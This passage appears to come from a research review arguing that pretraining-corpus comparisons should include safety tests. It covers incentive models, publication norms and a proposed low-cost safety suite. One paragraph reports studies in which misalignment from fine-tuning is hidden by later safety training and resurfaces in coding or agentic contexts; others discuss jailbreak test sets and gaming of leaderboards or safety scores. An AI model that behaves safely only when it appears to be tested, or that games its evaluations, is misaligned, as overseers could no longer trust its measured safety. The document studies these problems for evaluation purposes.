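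A base model's safety score is therefore an unreliable guide to the finished model, so the case for waiting until post-training is sound on this point. But in the 4chan experiment, identical post-training gave very different results for models pretrained on two different corpora, which gives a team reason to compare corpora for safety. It would need to do so after post-training, which makes each comparison more expensive.

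### Whether post-training removes behaviour or hides it

In 2020, *RealToxicityPrompts*, which introduced the toxicity test of that name, already asked whether a language model can ever fully "forget" toxic text from its pretraining. The paper reports an attempt to correct trained models by continuing their pretraining on selected text. The models then produced less toxic language unprompted, but could still continue a prompt with abuse.

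More recent experiments show how a standard safety test can miss behaviour that later training has only suppressed. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned GPT models on insecure code, which made them behave badly in unrelated conversations, and then trained them on helpful and harmless answers. With more of these answers, the models misbehaved less in standard tests, but they still misbehaved when the prompt set up a coding task. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a related result from 2025, in which ordinary alignment training made a model behave safely in chat but not when it carried out tasks as an agent. In both cases the bad behaviour came from training after pretraining, so the results show that later training can hide a problem, but not that a poorly chosen pretraining corpus creates one.

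The pretraining corpus can also fail to protect a model from later harmful training. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. All the models began to give harmful answers on other subjects, and no corpus gave consistent protection. When the team instead fine-tuned the models on over 700 million tokens of harmless questions and code, misalignment rates generally stayed where post-training had left them. Maini and colleagues, by contrast, saw a sharp rise in successful attacks after harmless mathematics training. Tice and colleagues measured choices between two written options, which may be more stable than the compliance with harmful requests that Maini and colleagues measured.

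On balance, the evidence suggests that the choice of pretraining corpus still affects safety after post-training. Several research groups found that differences between models trained on different corpora remained after identical post-training, in models from 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. It's much less clear how large these differences would be after the longer post-training that leading companies use, or in models hundreds of times larger.

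### What choosing by capability alone costs

Differences can survive without affecting the choice of corpus, if capability and safety go together. The cost of ignoring safety depends on the correlation between the two across the corpora a team is comparing. Suppose that a team has ten candidates, that higher safety scores mean safer models, and that both scores follow a joint normal distribution, the two-variable form of the bell curve. Measure each score in standard deviations from the average candidate, and call the capability score $C$, the safety score $S$ and their correlation $r$. Then

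$$E[S\mid C]=rC,\qquad E[C_{\text{best of 10}}]\approx1.54,\qquad E[S_{\text{chosen}}]\approx1.54\,r$$

The first equation gives the expected safety of a corpus whose capability is known. The second gives the expected capability of the most capable of ten corpora, which is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Combining them gives the expected safety of the corpus the team picks.

The table puts this into practical units using a standard deviation of 3.5 points. Chang and colleagues measured that spread across 25 corpora, in the share of jailbreak prompts that finished models failed to refuse.

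| Correlation $r$ | Expected safety of the chosen corpus | Change in failures to refuse, against the average corpus | Extra failures to refuse, against the safest corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | −0.46 | 1.6 points more | 7.0 points |
| 0 | 0 | None | 5.4 points |
| 0.3 | +0.46 | 1.6 points fewer | 3.8 points |

If the correlation is zero, a team that looks only at capability does no worse on safety than one that picks a corpus at random, but it misses the chance to find a safer one. The last column shows how much safety it could gain by choosing the safest corpus if it could measure safety perfectly, which it can't do with one model per corpus. Chang and colleagues attributed 49 percent of the variation between models to the corpus, so a single model's safety score has a correlation of about 0.7 (the square root of 0.49) with its corpus's true score. A team choosing on that score alone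 would gain about 3.8 points over the average corpus instead of 5.4.

The value of $r$ is uncertain. Ren and colleagues measured correlations between capability and safety tests across models of very different sizes, not across corpora. The results from *Alignment Pretraining* allow a rough estimate. Across its 11 variants, average capability and safety after post-training correlate at about −0.55, so the more capable models tended to be less safe. But the 95 percent range would run from −0.86 to 0.07 even if these were 11 unrelated corpora, and they are versions of a single corpus, most with synthetic documents about AI added. The four variants in *Safety Pretraining* with both scores give a correlation of about +0.3, but four are too few to show much.

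Ordinary corpora would give a more useful estimate. Researchers could compare the capability scores that Magnusson and colleagues published with the refusal rates Chang and colleagues measured for the same 25 corpora. The estimate would still be very uncertain, because detecting a true correlation of −0.3 four times out of five would take about 85 corpora.

A team can recognize that selecting data by capability score led to a poor choice without knowing $r$. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, the model trained on the unfiltered corpus had the highest capability score, 49 percent, and a misalignment rate of 34.9 percent after post-training. The model trained on the filtered corpus with good examples added at the end scored 48 percent on capability and 11.9 percent on misalignment. Most developers would probably give up one percentage point of capability for that reduction in misalignment,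 although the result comes from one training run of each kind.

A simple policy would be to pick the safest of the three most capable corpora. If capability and safety are unrelated, a team choosing among ten corpora this way would lose about 0.47 standard deviations of capability on average, compared with picking the most capable one. It would gain 0.85 standard deviations of safety if its safety test were perfect, or about 0.6 if the test were as noisy as a single model's refusal rate. In the jailbreak study, 0.6 standard deviations is about 2 percentage points.

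## The view that competition and credit explain the omission

A team can choose the safest of its most capable corpora only if it tests them for safety. A first test takes little compute, so a team that skips it may do so because it has nothing to gain from the result. Teams get credit from reviewers, leaderboards and customers for high capability scores and savings in compute. They get little for a safety score, and a bad one could send users to a rival corpus. On this view, researchers can care about safety and still leave it out because they would gain more by spending the time on other work.

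### Paying for one task out of two

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) develops an economic model of this problem. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents expected teachers to drill the basic skills that the exam tested and neglect creative thinking, which it did not measure.

In a simple version of the model, a worker spends time $t_1$ on one task and $t_2$ on another. The employer pays $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ for each unit of measured progress. The cost of the effort to the worker, $C$, depends only on the total time, so the worker chooses $t_1$ and $t_2$ to maximise

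$$\alpha_1t_1+\alpha_2t_2-C(t_1+t_2)$$

A worker who moves an hour from the second task to the first works the same total hours and earns an extra $\alpha_1-\alpha_2$. If the employer pays only for the first task, a worker who cares only about pay spends no time on the second, however much the employer values that task.

The employer could pay for both tasks, but this works badly when one of them is hard to measure. A worker who dislikes risk wants compensation for pay that depends partly on luck, and in the model this compensation grows with the square of the noise. At the same rate per point, a refusal score that varies by 3.44 points between models would require about three times as much compensation as a capability score that varies by 2. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that an employer may do better to pay a flat wage even when one task is easy to measure, because rewarding that task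 would draw attention away from the other.

Suppose a data team has a free week to either improve its quality filter or set up a safety test. The test needs little computing but takes staff time to set up. A better filter can raise DCLM's CORE score by several points. On the same leaderboard, even a large improvement on BBQ, the bias test, would barely change the team's standing, so a team that wants a high rank would do better to work on the filter.

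The model fits research imperfectly, because no single employer sets the team's rewards. Managers, reviewers and users each control some of them, and researchers also do some work because they think it matters.

Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should put the tasks that are easiest to measure into one job and the rest into another, which suggests why AI companies divide the work as they do. A company does roughly this when one team chooses data by capability score and another handles safety in post-training. The arrangement works well if the two tasks are separable, but the choice of data can affect how the finished model behaves. The data team can therefore improve its capability score while creating safety problems that the other team has to fix.

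### What data papers and companies advertise

If the view is right, teams should compete on the scores that earlier teams made prominent. Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025) did so in *Data-Efficient Pretraining with Group-Level Data Influence Modeling*. Their method, Group-MATES, selects documents by their combined effect on a model instead of judging each one separately. They tested it on DCLM and used CORE as their headline score.

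The abstract reports a 10 percent improvement in CORE over DCLM-Baseline and a new state of the art. The 10 percent figure comes from the 412M model, whose score rose from 21.4 to 23.5. The 1.4B model's score rose from 29.5 to 30.7, or about 4 percent. The abstract gives the larger figure without the model size, as one would expect if readers reward big gains.

Neither compute nor the method prevented a safety test of Group-MATES. Selecting the data added about 7 percent to the compute for the 1.4B run, and that addition was roughly ninety times the estimated compute for running BBQ on the finished model. Group-MATES selects text that lowers the loss on a set of reference tasks, which Yu and colleagues note can be any tasks available during pretraining. The reference tasks could have included examples of an assistant declining a harmful request.

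Teams also have an innocent reason to adopt CORE. A team that invented its own score could not compare its corpus with earlier ones, and readers might suspect it of choosing a test that favoured its corpus. Shared benchmarks are meant to prevent both problems. But because teams adopt the same benchmark, the choices that DCLM's organisers made in 2024 now shape what other teams compete on.

Li and colleagues announced DCLM-Baseline with capability scores and savings in compute. In the abstract, they report that it scored 64 percent on MMLU, 6.6 percentage points more than MAP-Neo, the previous best model with open training data, and used 40 percent less compute. They also report that it matched Llama 3 8B's average score on 53 tasks with 6.6 times less compute. They put the results of their bias and toxicity tests in an appendix.

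Companies that sell data curation advertise similar gains. In its *Technical Deep-Dive*, DatologyAI claims that a 2.7B model trained on its smaller, curated version of RedPajama, an open corpus, averaged 60.5 percent across 15 benchmarks, compared with 52.0 percent for the original. It also claims that a model could match the original's accuracy with 86.9 percent less compute, and that customers could answer queries at up to 2.1 times lower cost by using a smaller model.

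A customer can easily convert the compute claim into money. If the saving applied to its own model, a $1 million training run would cost $131,000. A lower rate of harmful answers is much harder to price, especially for a customer that plans to do its own post-training. The post is partly an advertisement, with an invitation to join a waiting list, and all its results are DatologyAI's own. It is good evidence of what the company expects buyers to want, but it does not show that buyers would ignore a safety score if offered one.

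### What reviewers and leaderboards reward

*The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers about leaderboards for language models. All three who worked on natural language processing said that reviewers expected them to compare their methods with the state of the art, and one called this a tradition. The two researchers in human-computer interaction and the two in systems and privacy reported no such pressure. One participant said that reviewers had asked why a study did not use larger models, which the researcher could not afford to run.

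These interviews are direct testimony that reviewers in the most relevant field reward comparisons on established scores. But eight people are a very small sample, and the interviews were about how researchers choose and compare models. None of the reported comments shows that a reviewer marked down a data paper for including a safety test or would have ignored the result.

A larger study of published papers supports the same conclusion. Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, read 100 highly cited papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, all from NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. They labelled more than 3,500 sentences by the qualities the papers presented as desirable. Performance appeared in 96 papers, efficiency in 84 and novelty in 77. Only one paper discussed possible negative effects of its work, and one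 more mentioned them.

Birhane and colleagues argue that these papers show what researchers think their community values, because acceptance at a top conference helps a career and authors write to persuade reviewers. That is plausible, but the sample contains only successful papers. Showing that attention to harm lowers the chance of acceptance would require rejected papers as well. The sample also ends in 2019, before most of the work on choosing data for large language models.

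A later study, *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025), covers more papers in less depth. It used word lists to find ten values in 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. Papers on computer vision, for example, stressed performance, novelty and methods that generalise. Over the period, AI researchers came to mention seven of the ten values more often, so they were not simply replacing other concerns with performance. However, abstracts are short and meant to promote the paper, and the word lists can't detect tests that researchers ran but left out of the abstract.

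*Position* (2024), which argues for publishing negative results, says that both authors and reviewers put too much weight on predictive performance. But it concedes that papers often consider secondary measures, such as efficiency, interpretability and robustness. Papers could therefore report a safety score beside the main result.

Evidence from leaderboards shows how much effort companies put into scores the public watches. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of two million contests on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers from two anonymous models. It found that some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

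Private testing of this kind can raise a score without improving any model. If all 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only because of random noise, the highest score would be about two standard deviations above the true level. Companies can also train for the test. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70 percent increased its win rate on a related test from 23.5 to 49.9 percent.

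Many of the team worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, though they disclose this. Chatbot Arena also ranks finished chat models, which have much higher commercial stakes than an open corpus. The study supports the claim that companies work hard to raise visible scores. If a safety score became equally visible, companies would have a reason both to improve it and to game it.

Researchers can also earn credit by measuring what others leave out. An NLP researcher told Sadeghi and colleagues that new research comes from small areas where existing models do badly. *Safety Pretraining* and *Alignment Pretraining* are both built around safety outcomes. So publishing incentives don't discourage safety testing in general. They seem to divide researchers into those who write about safety and measure it, and those who write about data selection and measure capability.

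### The problem of going first

A dataset publisher might also fear that a safety score would help its rivals. If it reported that models trained on its corpus complied with a quarter of harmful requests, readers might take this as a warning, even if models trained on a rival's corpus would have complied with half.

The table shows this as a game between two publishers, with invented numbers. Each starts with 10 units of credit. Reporting a safety score takes 1 unit of staff time. If only one publisher reports, it loses 3 units of credit to the other. If both report, readers can compare the corpora, and each publisher gains 2 units from new users who care about safety. Publisher A's credit comes first in each cell.

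| | B reports | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **A reports** | 11, 11 | 6, 13 |
| **A stays silent** | 13, 6 | 10, 10 |

B gets more credit by staying silent, whatever A does. If A reports, B receives 13 by staying silent and 11 by reporting. If A stays silent, B receives 10 by staying silent and 6 by reporting. The same is true for A, so both stay silent and receive 10, although each would receive 11 if both reported.

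The result depends on where the lost credit goes. If the 3 units went to other corpora instead of to B, then when A reported, B would receive 10 by staying silent and 11 by reporting too. Neither publisher would want to go first, but both would report if each expected the other to. Agreeing on a common test and a release date might then be enough to get both to report. With the numbers in the table, an agreement would fail without enforcement, since each publisher would gain by breaking it. Economists who study disclosure also consider the case where readers assume the worst about a silent publisher, and there going first could benefit a publisher.

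There is some evidence that developers fear bad publicity. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten people from companies and non-profits that develop models. One said companies don't report environmental figures because they don't want to look bad.

But for open corpora, there's little sign that being the first to disclose safety results harms a publisher. Li and colleagues disclosed their model's poor score on CivilComments, and other teams still built on DCLM. Nguyen and colleagues published attack success rates for models trained on MixtureVitae and three other corpora. Publishers can test rivals' public corpora this way without their consent, so they needn't be the only ones with a disclosed score. Both teams put these results in appendices, where few readers may have noticed them, and a more prominent bad score might have done more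 harm.

### Closed laboratories

AI companies rarely publish the experiments they use to choose pretraining data. Li and colleagues point out that even the companies behind Llama, Mistral and Gemma, which release their models' parameters, describe the training data only in broad terms, if at all. Outsiders can't tell from these descriptions which corpora a company compared, which scores it used to choose between them, or whether anyone tested the proxy models for safety.

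The documents contain more information about finished models. Reuel and colleagues scored 186 release reports from 0 to 3 for how much detail they gave on bias, sensitive content, privacy and four other social impacts. Reports from developers averaged 0.77, while evaluations by outside groups averaged 2.64. Part of the gap comes from the method, since the researchers found many of the outside evaluations by searching for those topics. Sensitive content, which includes hate speech and violence, received the most consistent coverage.

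The interviews come closest to direct evidence for the argument from competition. One person at a for-profit developer said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." Another interviewee said that businesses focus on toxicity because they fear damage to their reputation, and see less of this risk in bias. Competition can therefore encourage safety tests when customers or the press would notice a failure. These comments are about evaluating models for release, so they do not establish how a data team chooses between corpora.

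A closed company may also have stronger reasons to test its data than an open research group. If a bad corpus makes post-training harder or leads its model to give an embarrassing answer, the company has to deal with the consequences, whereas the publisher of an open corpus usually doesn't. But a company that found a useful safety test for corpora would have little reason to share it with competitors. It would be just as silent if it had run no such tests as if it had kept the results secret, so its silence shouldn't count as evidence for either.

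### Habit, inherited code and good intentions

The same pattern could arise without much competition. Researchers may reuse the tests from their last project or run the ones that came with the code. Sadeghi and colleagues found that people who had found a satisfactory model tended to keep using it in later projects. One researcher said that the need to compare with earlier papers strongly influenced the choice of models. Teams probably choose tests in a similar way.

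Evaluation code reinforces such habits. Li and colleagues built DCLM's suite on LLM-Foundry, an existing collection of training and evaluation tools. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed 42 researchers with experience in language model safety, and most expected a safety benchmark to come with at least runnable code and a minimal example. A team may ignore a good test because nobody has adapted it to base models, even if reviewers would have welcomed the result.

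This convincingly explains the lack of refusal tests, which need written answers and usually post-training. It does not work for BBQ, which every DCLM entrant already runs. But later teams that report only CORE may be repeating a technical choice by DCLM's organisers, who limited CORE to tasks that give steady scores in small models.

Changes over time can help separate habit from incentives, because developers acting from habit alone should keep using a test. Reuel and colleagues found that Meta reported bias evaluations in detail for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. Across all developers, the average score for environmental reporting fell from 1.43 for seven models released in late 2022 to 0.18 for eleven released in the third quarter of 2025. Developers had been able to report these figures, so difficulty is a poor explanation for why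 they stopped. One interviewee said that developers play down bias in the current political climate.

Those examples favour incentives over habit as the explanation, but they concern finished models, and the trend isn't uniform. The average score for bias reporting rose from 0.32 to 1.09 between the second and third quarters of 2025. Another interviewee said instead that bias reporting has gaps because bias depends on context and good tests do not exist.

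Reuel and colleagues found that companies and non-profit groups both averaged 0.56, which counts against competition for customers as the main cause. If it were, non-profit groups should report more than companies. Academic groups averaged 0.77. Non-profit groups may have less money and fewer staff, as one interviewee suggested, and this could hide an effect of competition. They may also compete for citations and grants.

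Some papers that leave safety out of their rankings, including DCLM and DataDecide, call for more attention to it. These statements rule out the explanation that the researchers thought safety was irrelevant. They fit the multitask model, in which people neglect an unrewarded task that they or their employers value. They also fit the simpler explanation that the researchers ran out of time or considered safety a separate project.

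A weakness of the argument from competition is that it can explain almost anything researchers say about safety. If they don't mention safety, it can be said that they had no incentive to, and if they call safety important but don't test for it, that their incentives outweighed their concern. Testing the argument would require observing what happens when the rewards change.

On the present evidence, credit and competition explain quite well why papers feature capability scores most prominently. They are a less certain explanation for why so many teams run no safety test, since a result in an appendix would take up little space and probably do little harm. Most of the evidence is circumstantial, because it comes from what researchers publish and not from how they decided what to test.

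Peer reviews would be more direct evidence. Some conferences publish them, so researchers could count how often reviewers of data-selection papers ask for another capability benchmark and how often they ask for a safety test. Researchers could also run an experiment, sending reviewers two versions of the same paper, with and without a safety result, and comparing their scores.

Interviews and surveys could ask data teams which tests they considered for a particular corpus and why they dropped them. Recruiting these teams would be difficult. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of people who develop safety benchmarks, had few participants, partly because people in industry were hard to recruit. It also warns that participants may describe their work in ways that make them look competent. Planning documents from the time of the decision would be more reliable than memory, but at closed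 laboratories only the companies have them.

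## Proposals for a cheap standard safety suite

If teams mostly run the tests that come with their evaluation code, one remedy is to put safety tests in that code. A safety suite is a fixed set of safety tests that every team runs in the same way on every model it compares. With a shared suite, teams would not have to write their own tests or justify their choice of tests, and readers could compare one team's corpus with another's.

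Researchers have already built most of the parts of a standard safety suite. Some have written safety tests for base models, and others maintain large suites for chat models. The three-stage design described below combines these tools. None of these groups has proposed it in this form, but Maini and colleagues came close by testing their models after pretraining, post-training and further fine-tuning.

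### Tests that work on base models

Most tests of harmful requests are designed for models that answer questions. To test base models, Maini and colleagues rewrote existing sets of harmful requests as the beginnings of texts for the model to continue. A question about how to pick a lock, for instance, might become "To pick a lock, first". They released the prompts and say that developers can use them to monitor safety during pretraining. Results on the prompts differed clearly between models trained on their standard corpus and those trained on their safety corpus. Sam and colleagues later used the same test.

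*Safety Mid-Training* (2026) tested untuned models on the same harmful requests as tuned ones, using up to 300 from each benchmark. This makes scores before and after tuning easy to compare, but an untuned model may give a harmless reply only because it doesn't recognise the prompt as a request.

Very small models can also be useful for studying bias. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) used BabyLM, a training corpus small enough for a university group to use cheaply. Deleting the toxic or hateful sentences, about 3.4 percent of the corpus's sentences, significantly reduced the model's measured bias and slightly lowered its general performance. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences lowered performance by as much but reduced bias less, so the loss of text alone could not explain the drop in bias. Having another language model rewrite the toxic sentences instead reduced bias only slightly.

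That experiment is a data ablation with a safety outcome and a good control, though its result may not hold for much larger models. Maini and colleagues, by contrast, found that harmful requests succeeded more often on their models after they removed all the text rated unsafe. In both cases, the filter would have scored better on a suite that measured only bias.

Multiple-choice tests are easier to run because teams already use software that supports them. The best-known package is the evaluation harness from the research group EleutherAI, and many of its capability tests also appear in data ablations. NVIDIA's guide to the harness, *LM Harness Evaluation Type*, lists TruthfulQA and ETHICS under truthfulness and ethics. Ren and colleagues found that scores on both tests mostly track capability, so they would be poor choices for a safety suite. The harness also includes CrowS-Pairs, which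 compares the probabilities a model gives to a stereotyped sentence and a slightly altered version. It works on base models, and its scores had no clear relationship with capability.

### Suites built for chat models

*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) combined five benchmarks that cover violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. It tested 24 models, all trained to chat or follow instructions. Only BBQ, the bias test, is multiple-choice. The other four require written answers, which two LLM judges grade.

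AILuminate, a benchmark from the non-profit consortium MLCommons, grades the safety of chat systems on a scale from Poor to Excellent. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) ran AILuminate prompts on versions of the open model OLMo 3 from different stages of training and calculated unofficial grades. So teams can use the prompts to compare training stages, but only once a model can hold a conversation.

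The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) maintains another toolkit. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) used nine of its benchmarks to track a model's safety during fine-tuning. The benchmarks cover harmful requests, jailbreaks, refusals of harmless requests, stereotypes and hazardous knowledge. Most use WildGuard, an open classifier, as the grader.

| Suite | Relevant tests | How it scores them | Use on base models |
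|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI harness | TruthfulQA, ETHICS, CrowS-Pairs | Probability of each option or sentence | Yes |
| Completion prompts by Maini and colleagues | Harmful requests rewritten as beginnings of texts | Whether the model continues harmfully | Yes |
| HELM Safety | BBQ and four tests with written answers | Exact match for BBQ, LLM judges for the rest | BBQ only |
| Ai2 toolkit | Nine benchmarks in the fine-tuning study | Open classifiers, with exact match for BBQ and WMDP (hazardous knowledge) | BBQ, WMDP and ToxiGen |
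| AILuminate | Harmful prompts for chat systems | Safety grade | No |

HELM Safety has become too easy for the best chat models. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025), six leading models of that year scored at least 0.92 out of 1 on every test except HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. This is less of a problem for data ablations, because the standard base model in the experiments by Maini and colleagues continued 44 percent of harmful prompts, leaving plenty of room to improve.

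### A design in three stages

Suppose a team compares 20 corpora by training a model of DCLM's 1B size on each, which takes 4,800 H100 hours in total. It could run inexpensive safety tests on all 20 models, then run more expensive tests on fewer models as it rules out corpora.

The team would run multiple-choice tests on all 20 models. A good choice is the half of BBQ in which the passage does not contain the answer. The right response is then that nobody can tell, but a small base model may seldom choose it. The team could instead compare the probabilities of the two people named in each question:

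$$b=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_i^{\text{stereotyped}}}{p_i^{\text{stereotyped}}+p_i^{\text{other}}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of questions, and $b$ is 0.5 when the model leans neither way on average. The score uses probabilities because Magnusson and colleagues found that they are often more informative about small models than right and wrong answers are. A score near 0.5 can also come from a model that doesn't understand the questions, so the team should interpret it together with the model's accuracy on the other half of BBQ.

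Next, the team would have the five most capable models continue about 3,000 prompts. Some could come from the harmful-request set by Maini and colleagues, and others could test for abuse. An open classifier would grade the continuations. The team should also report how many continuations are coherent, because the classifier can grade incoherent text as safe. Chang and colleagues excluded responses that only repeated themselves or echoed the prompt.

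The completion scores should serve as warnings, not as grounds for rejecting a corpus. In the experiment with 4chan data by Li, Chen and colleagues, the base model that was initially more toxic became the less toxic of the two after further training.

Finally, the team would teach the best three models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, using the same data and settings for each. Each token costs the same to train on at either stage, so the added share of training compute is the number of tuning tokens divided by the number of pretraining tokens:

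$$ \frac{T_{\text{tune}}}{D}=\frac{100\text{ million}}{28.8\text{ billion}}\approx0.35\%$$

Tuning on 100 million tokens would cover about 200,000 conversations of 500 tokens each and take about 50 minutes on one H100 at DCLM's 1B scale. Those tokens would equal 1.2 percent of the pretraining tokens in DCLM's smallest run and 0.07 percent of those in its shorter 7B run. Chang and colleagues used a much longer recipe, so brief tuning might not rank corpora the same way.

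The tuned models would then answer both harmful requests and harmless ones that sound suspicious. For the harmless requests, Maini and colleagues used four grades: helpful compliance, unhelpful compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. Separating unhelpful answers from refusals is especially useful with small models, which may fail to help through lack of ability rather than caution.

The team should repeat these tests after a short round of fine-tuning on school mathematics. In the experiments by Maini and colleagues, post-training nearly closed the gap between corpora, but this fine-tuning reopened it. One pass through GSM8K, the set of about 7,500 problems they used, adds very little compute.

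| Tests | Models | Added H100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, including all of BBQ | All 20 | About 4 |
| Graded continuations | Five most capable | Less than 1 |
| Brief tuning, then harmful and harmless requests | Three finalists | About 3 |

The total is about 8 hours, or less than 0.2 percent of the pretraining compute, if the chips run about as efficiently as in training. Pretraining each finalist twice more to check the result would add 30 percent.

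### How precise a test of 1,000 questions is

Even a perfectly graded test has some error because its questions are only a sample of those the team could have asked. If a model fails a share $p$ of $n$ independent questions, the standard error is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{1{,}000}}\approx1.6\text{ percentage points}$$

when the failure rate is 50 percent. The error in a difference between two models is larger by a factor of $\sqrt2$, since both scores are uncertain. At 95 percent confidence, the observed gap must be at least $1.96\times\sqrt2\times1.58$, or about 4.4 points.

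Many current tests are smaller than this. HELM Safety's recent run of BBQ used 999 questions, according to the *BBQ* page in Stanford AIMS's catalogue of benchmarks. The catalogue lists 100 prompts for *SimpleSafetyTests* and 400 for *HarmBench*. The table shows the gap that two models would need.

| Questions | Example | Gap needed near a 50% failure rate | Gap needed near 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
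| 100 | SimpleSafetyTests | 13.9 points | 8.3 points |
| 300 | Largest sample per benchmark in *Safety Mid-Training* | 8.0 points | 4.8 points |
| 400 | HarmBench | 6.9 points | 4.2 points |
| 1,000 | BBQ as run for HELM Safety (999) | 4.4 points | 2.6 points |
| 3,000 | The graded continuations above | 2.5 points | 1.5 points |

A team can detect smaller differences between two models by giving both the same questions and comparing their answers one by one. Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, so part of the error cancels. If the correlation between their answers is 0.5, the smallest detectable gap with 1,000 questions falls from 4.4 to 3.1 points.

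None of this accounts for differences between training runs. Adding the 3.44 points of variation between models in the jailbreak study by Chang and colleagues raises the gap needed to about 10.5 points with 1,000 questions, and it would still be 9.5 with unlimited questions. Adding questions beyond about 1,000 therefore helps very little, and a team with compute to spare should train another model instead. With three base models per corpus, the error Chang and colleagues measured fell to 1.99 points, which lowers the gap needed to about 5.5 points before counting the error from the questions.

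### A pilot on DataDecide's models

Before anyone asks teams to adopt a suite, its designers should find out which tests can detect differences between corpora. Running candidate tests on the models released with DataDecide would take the least compute. Magnusson and colleagues write that others can extend their work "with little extra compute" by running new evaluations on these models. They also suggest using DataDecide to look for tests that are sensitive at the models' sizes.

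Researchers would first run the multiple-choice and completion tests on the three 1B models trained on each of the 25 corpora. Differences among the three models trained on one corpus would give the seed variance, and differences between corpus averages would show how much the choice of data matters. They would then run the same tests on smaller models and calculate decision accuracy for safety, as Magnusson and colleagues did for capability. Running BBQ on all 1,050 models would take fewer than 200 H100 hours, or under $800 at $4 an hour, even if every model took as long as DCLM's 1B model.

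Chang and colleagues have already done part of this. They used all 75 of the 1B models to measure seed variance and the reliability of testing one model per corpus, and their prompts included both harmful and harmless requests.

They did not measure whether small models predict the safety of larger ones, because the only 150M and 300M models they used were trained on DCLM-Baseline. They also tested models after post-training, so their results don't show how well the cheaper tests of base models would work. But they released their judge's labels for every prompt. Someone could give the same 75 base models the brief tuning described above, which would take roughly 60 H100 hours, and see whether the corpora rank in a similar order.

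The pilot needs a rule for deciding which tests to keep. Let $h$ be the share of the variation between models that comes from the corpus. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the chance that one model from each of two corpora puts them in the right order is

$$P=\frac12+\frac{\arcsin\sqrt{h}}{\pi}$$

Chang and colleagues estimated $h$ at 0.49 for failures to refuse jailbreak prompts, which gives an accuracy of 75 percent, close to the 76.6 percent they observed. The corpus would have to account for about 65 percent of the variation for a test to be 80 percent accurate. Averaging three separately pretrained models per corpus would raise the jailbreak test's accuracy to about 83 percent.

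These figures apply when a team tests models of the size it cares about. Predictions from smaller models would probably be less accurate. Designers should drop any test whose decision accuracy is near 50 percent, however important its subject, because teams relying on it would be choosing corpora almost at random.

### Ranking corpora with safety scores

Even with good tests, benchmark designers have to decide how to present capability and safety results. The invented example below has three corpora. The safety score is 100 minus the percentage of harmful requests that the tuned model fulfils.

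| Corpus | Capability | Harmful requests fulfilled | Safety score | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52 | 30% | 70 | 4% |
| B | 50 | 18% | 82 | 6% |
| C | 46 | 8% | 92 | 15% |

A weighted average produces a single ranking, but the ranking depends on the weights. If capability counts for 80 percent and safety for 20, B ranks first with 56.4, followed by A with 55.6 and C with 55.2. A ranks first if capability counts for more than about 86 percent, and C ranks first if it counts for less than about 71. The weights are also misleading, because the safety scores are spread over 22 points and the capability scores over only 6. With a 20 percent weight, safety has almost as much influence on the ranking as capability.

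An average can also hide a bad result. Kaiyom and colleagues rank models in HELM Safety by the plain mean of the five tests. In the Future of Life Institute's figures, Grok-4 averaged 0.84 despite scoring only 0.40 on HarmBench, because it did well on the other four tests.

With a safety floor, the benchmark excludes any corpus that does worse than a fixed limit and ranks the others by capability. If the limit is 20 percent of harmful requests fulfilled, A is excluded and B wins. This prevents high capability from making up for poor safety, but the winner depends on where the organisers set the limit. C would win at 10 percent and A at 30 percent. Noise can also push a corpus over the limit. If B's true rate is 18 percent, a single model tested on 1,000 questions would score above 20 percent about three times in ten, assuming the seed variance from the jailbreak study. Organisers could handle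 this by requiring more training runs for any corpus close to the limit.

If the benchmark reports separate columns, no corpus wins, since each beats the others on at least one measure. Readers can see that C refuses 15 percent of harmless requests, a figure that neither of the other rules includes. A developer might accept that rate in a children's tutor but not in a medical assistant.

Separate columns are the best choice for a public benchmark because its users have different needs and the tests are still unproven. A team choosing data for one product has to settle on a single option, and a minimum score suits that decision better than an average. The team can set the minimum before seeing the scores, based on what the product can tolerate.

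### Tuning to the test

Once a safety score is public, teams have a reason to raise it without making models safer. A publisher could add refusals of the exact test prompts to its corpus. Overlap between the corpus and the test can also happen by accident, as it did in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. Organisers can search the corpus for sequences of words from the test, but this won't catch paraphrases. They could protect the test better by keeping some prompts private and running them on the submitted model themselves.

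Maini and colleagues deliberately added refusals to their corpus, and their models became more resistant to harmful requests. Doing so is legitimate as long as the improvement carries over to new requests.

Teams can also overfit without intending to. Suppose a team tests 16 filters that have no real effect on safety, training one model per filter and testing each model on 1,000 questions. The best would appear about 6.7 points safer than the average because of noise from the questions and the training runs. The team should retest the winning corpus with new questions and a new pretraining seed. Capability scores have the same problem, so it is a poor reason to leave safety out.

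### False assurance

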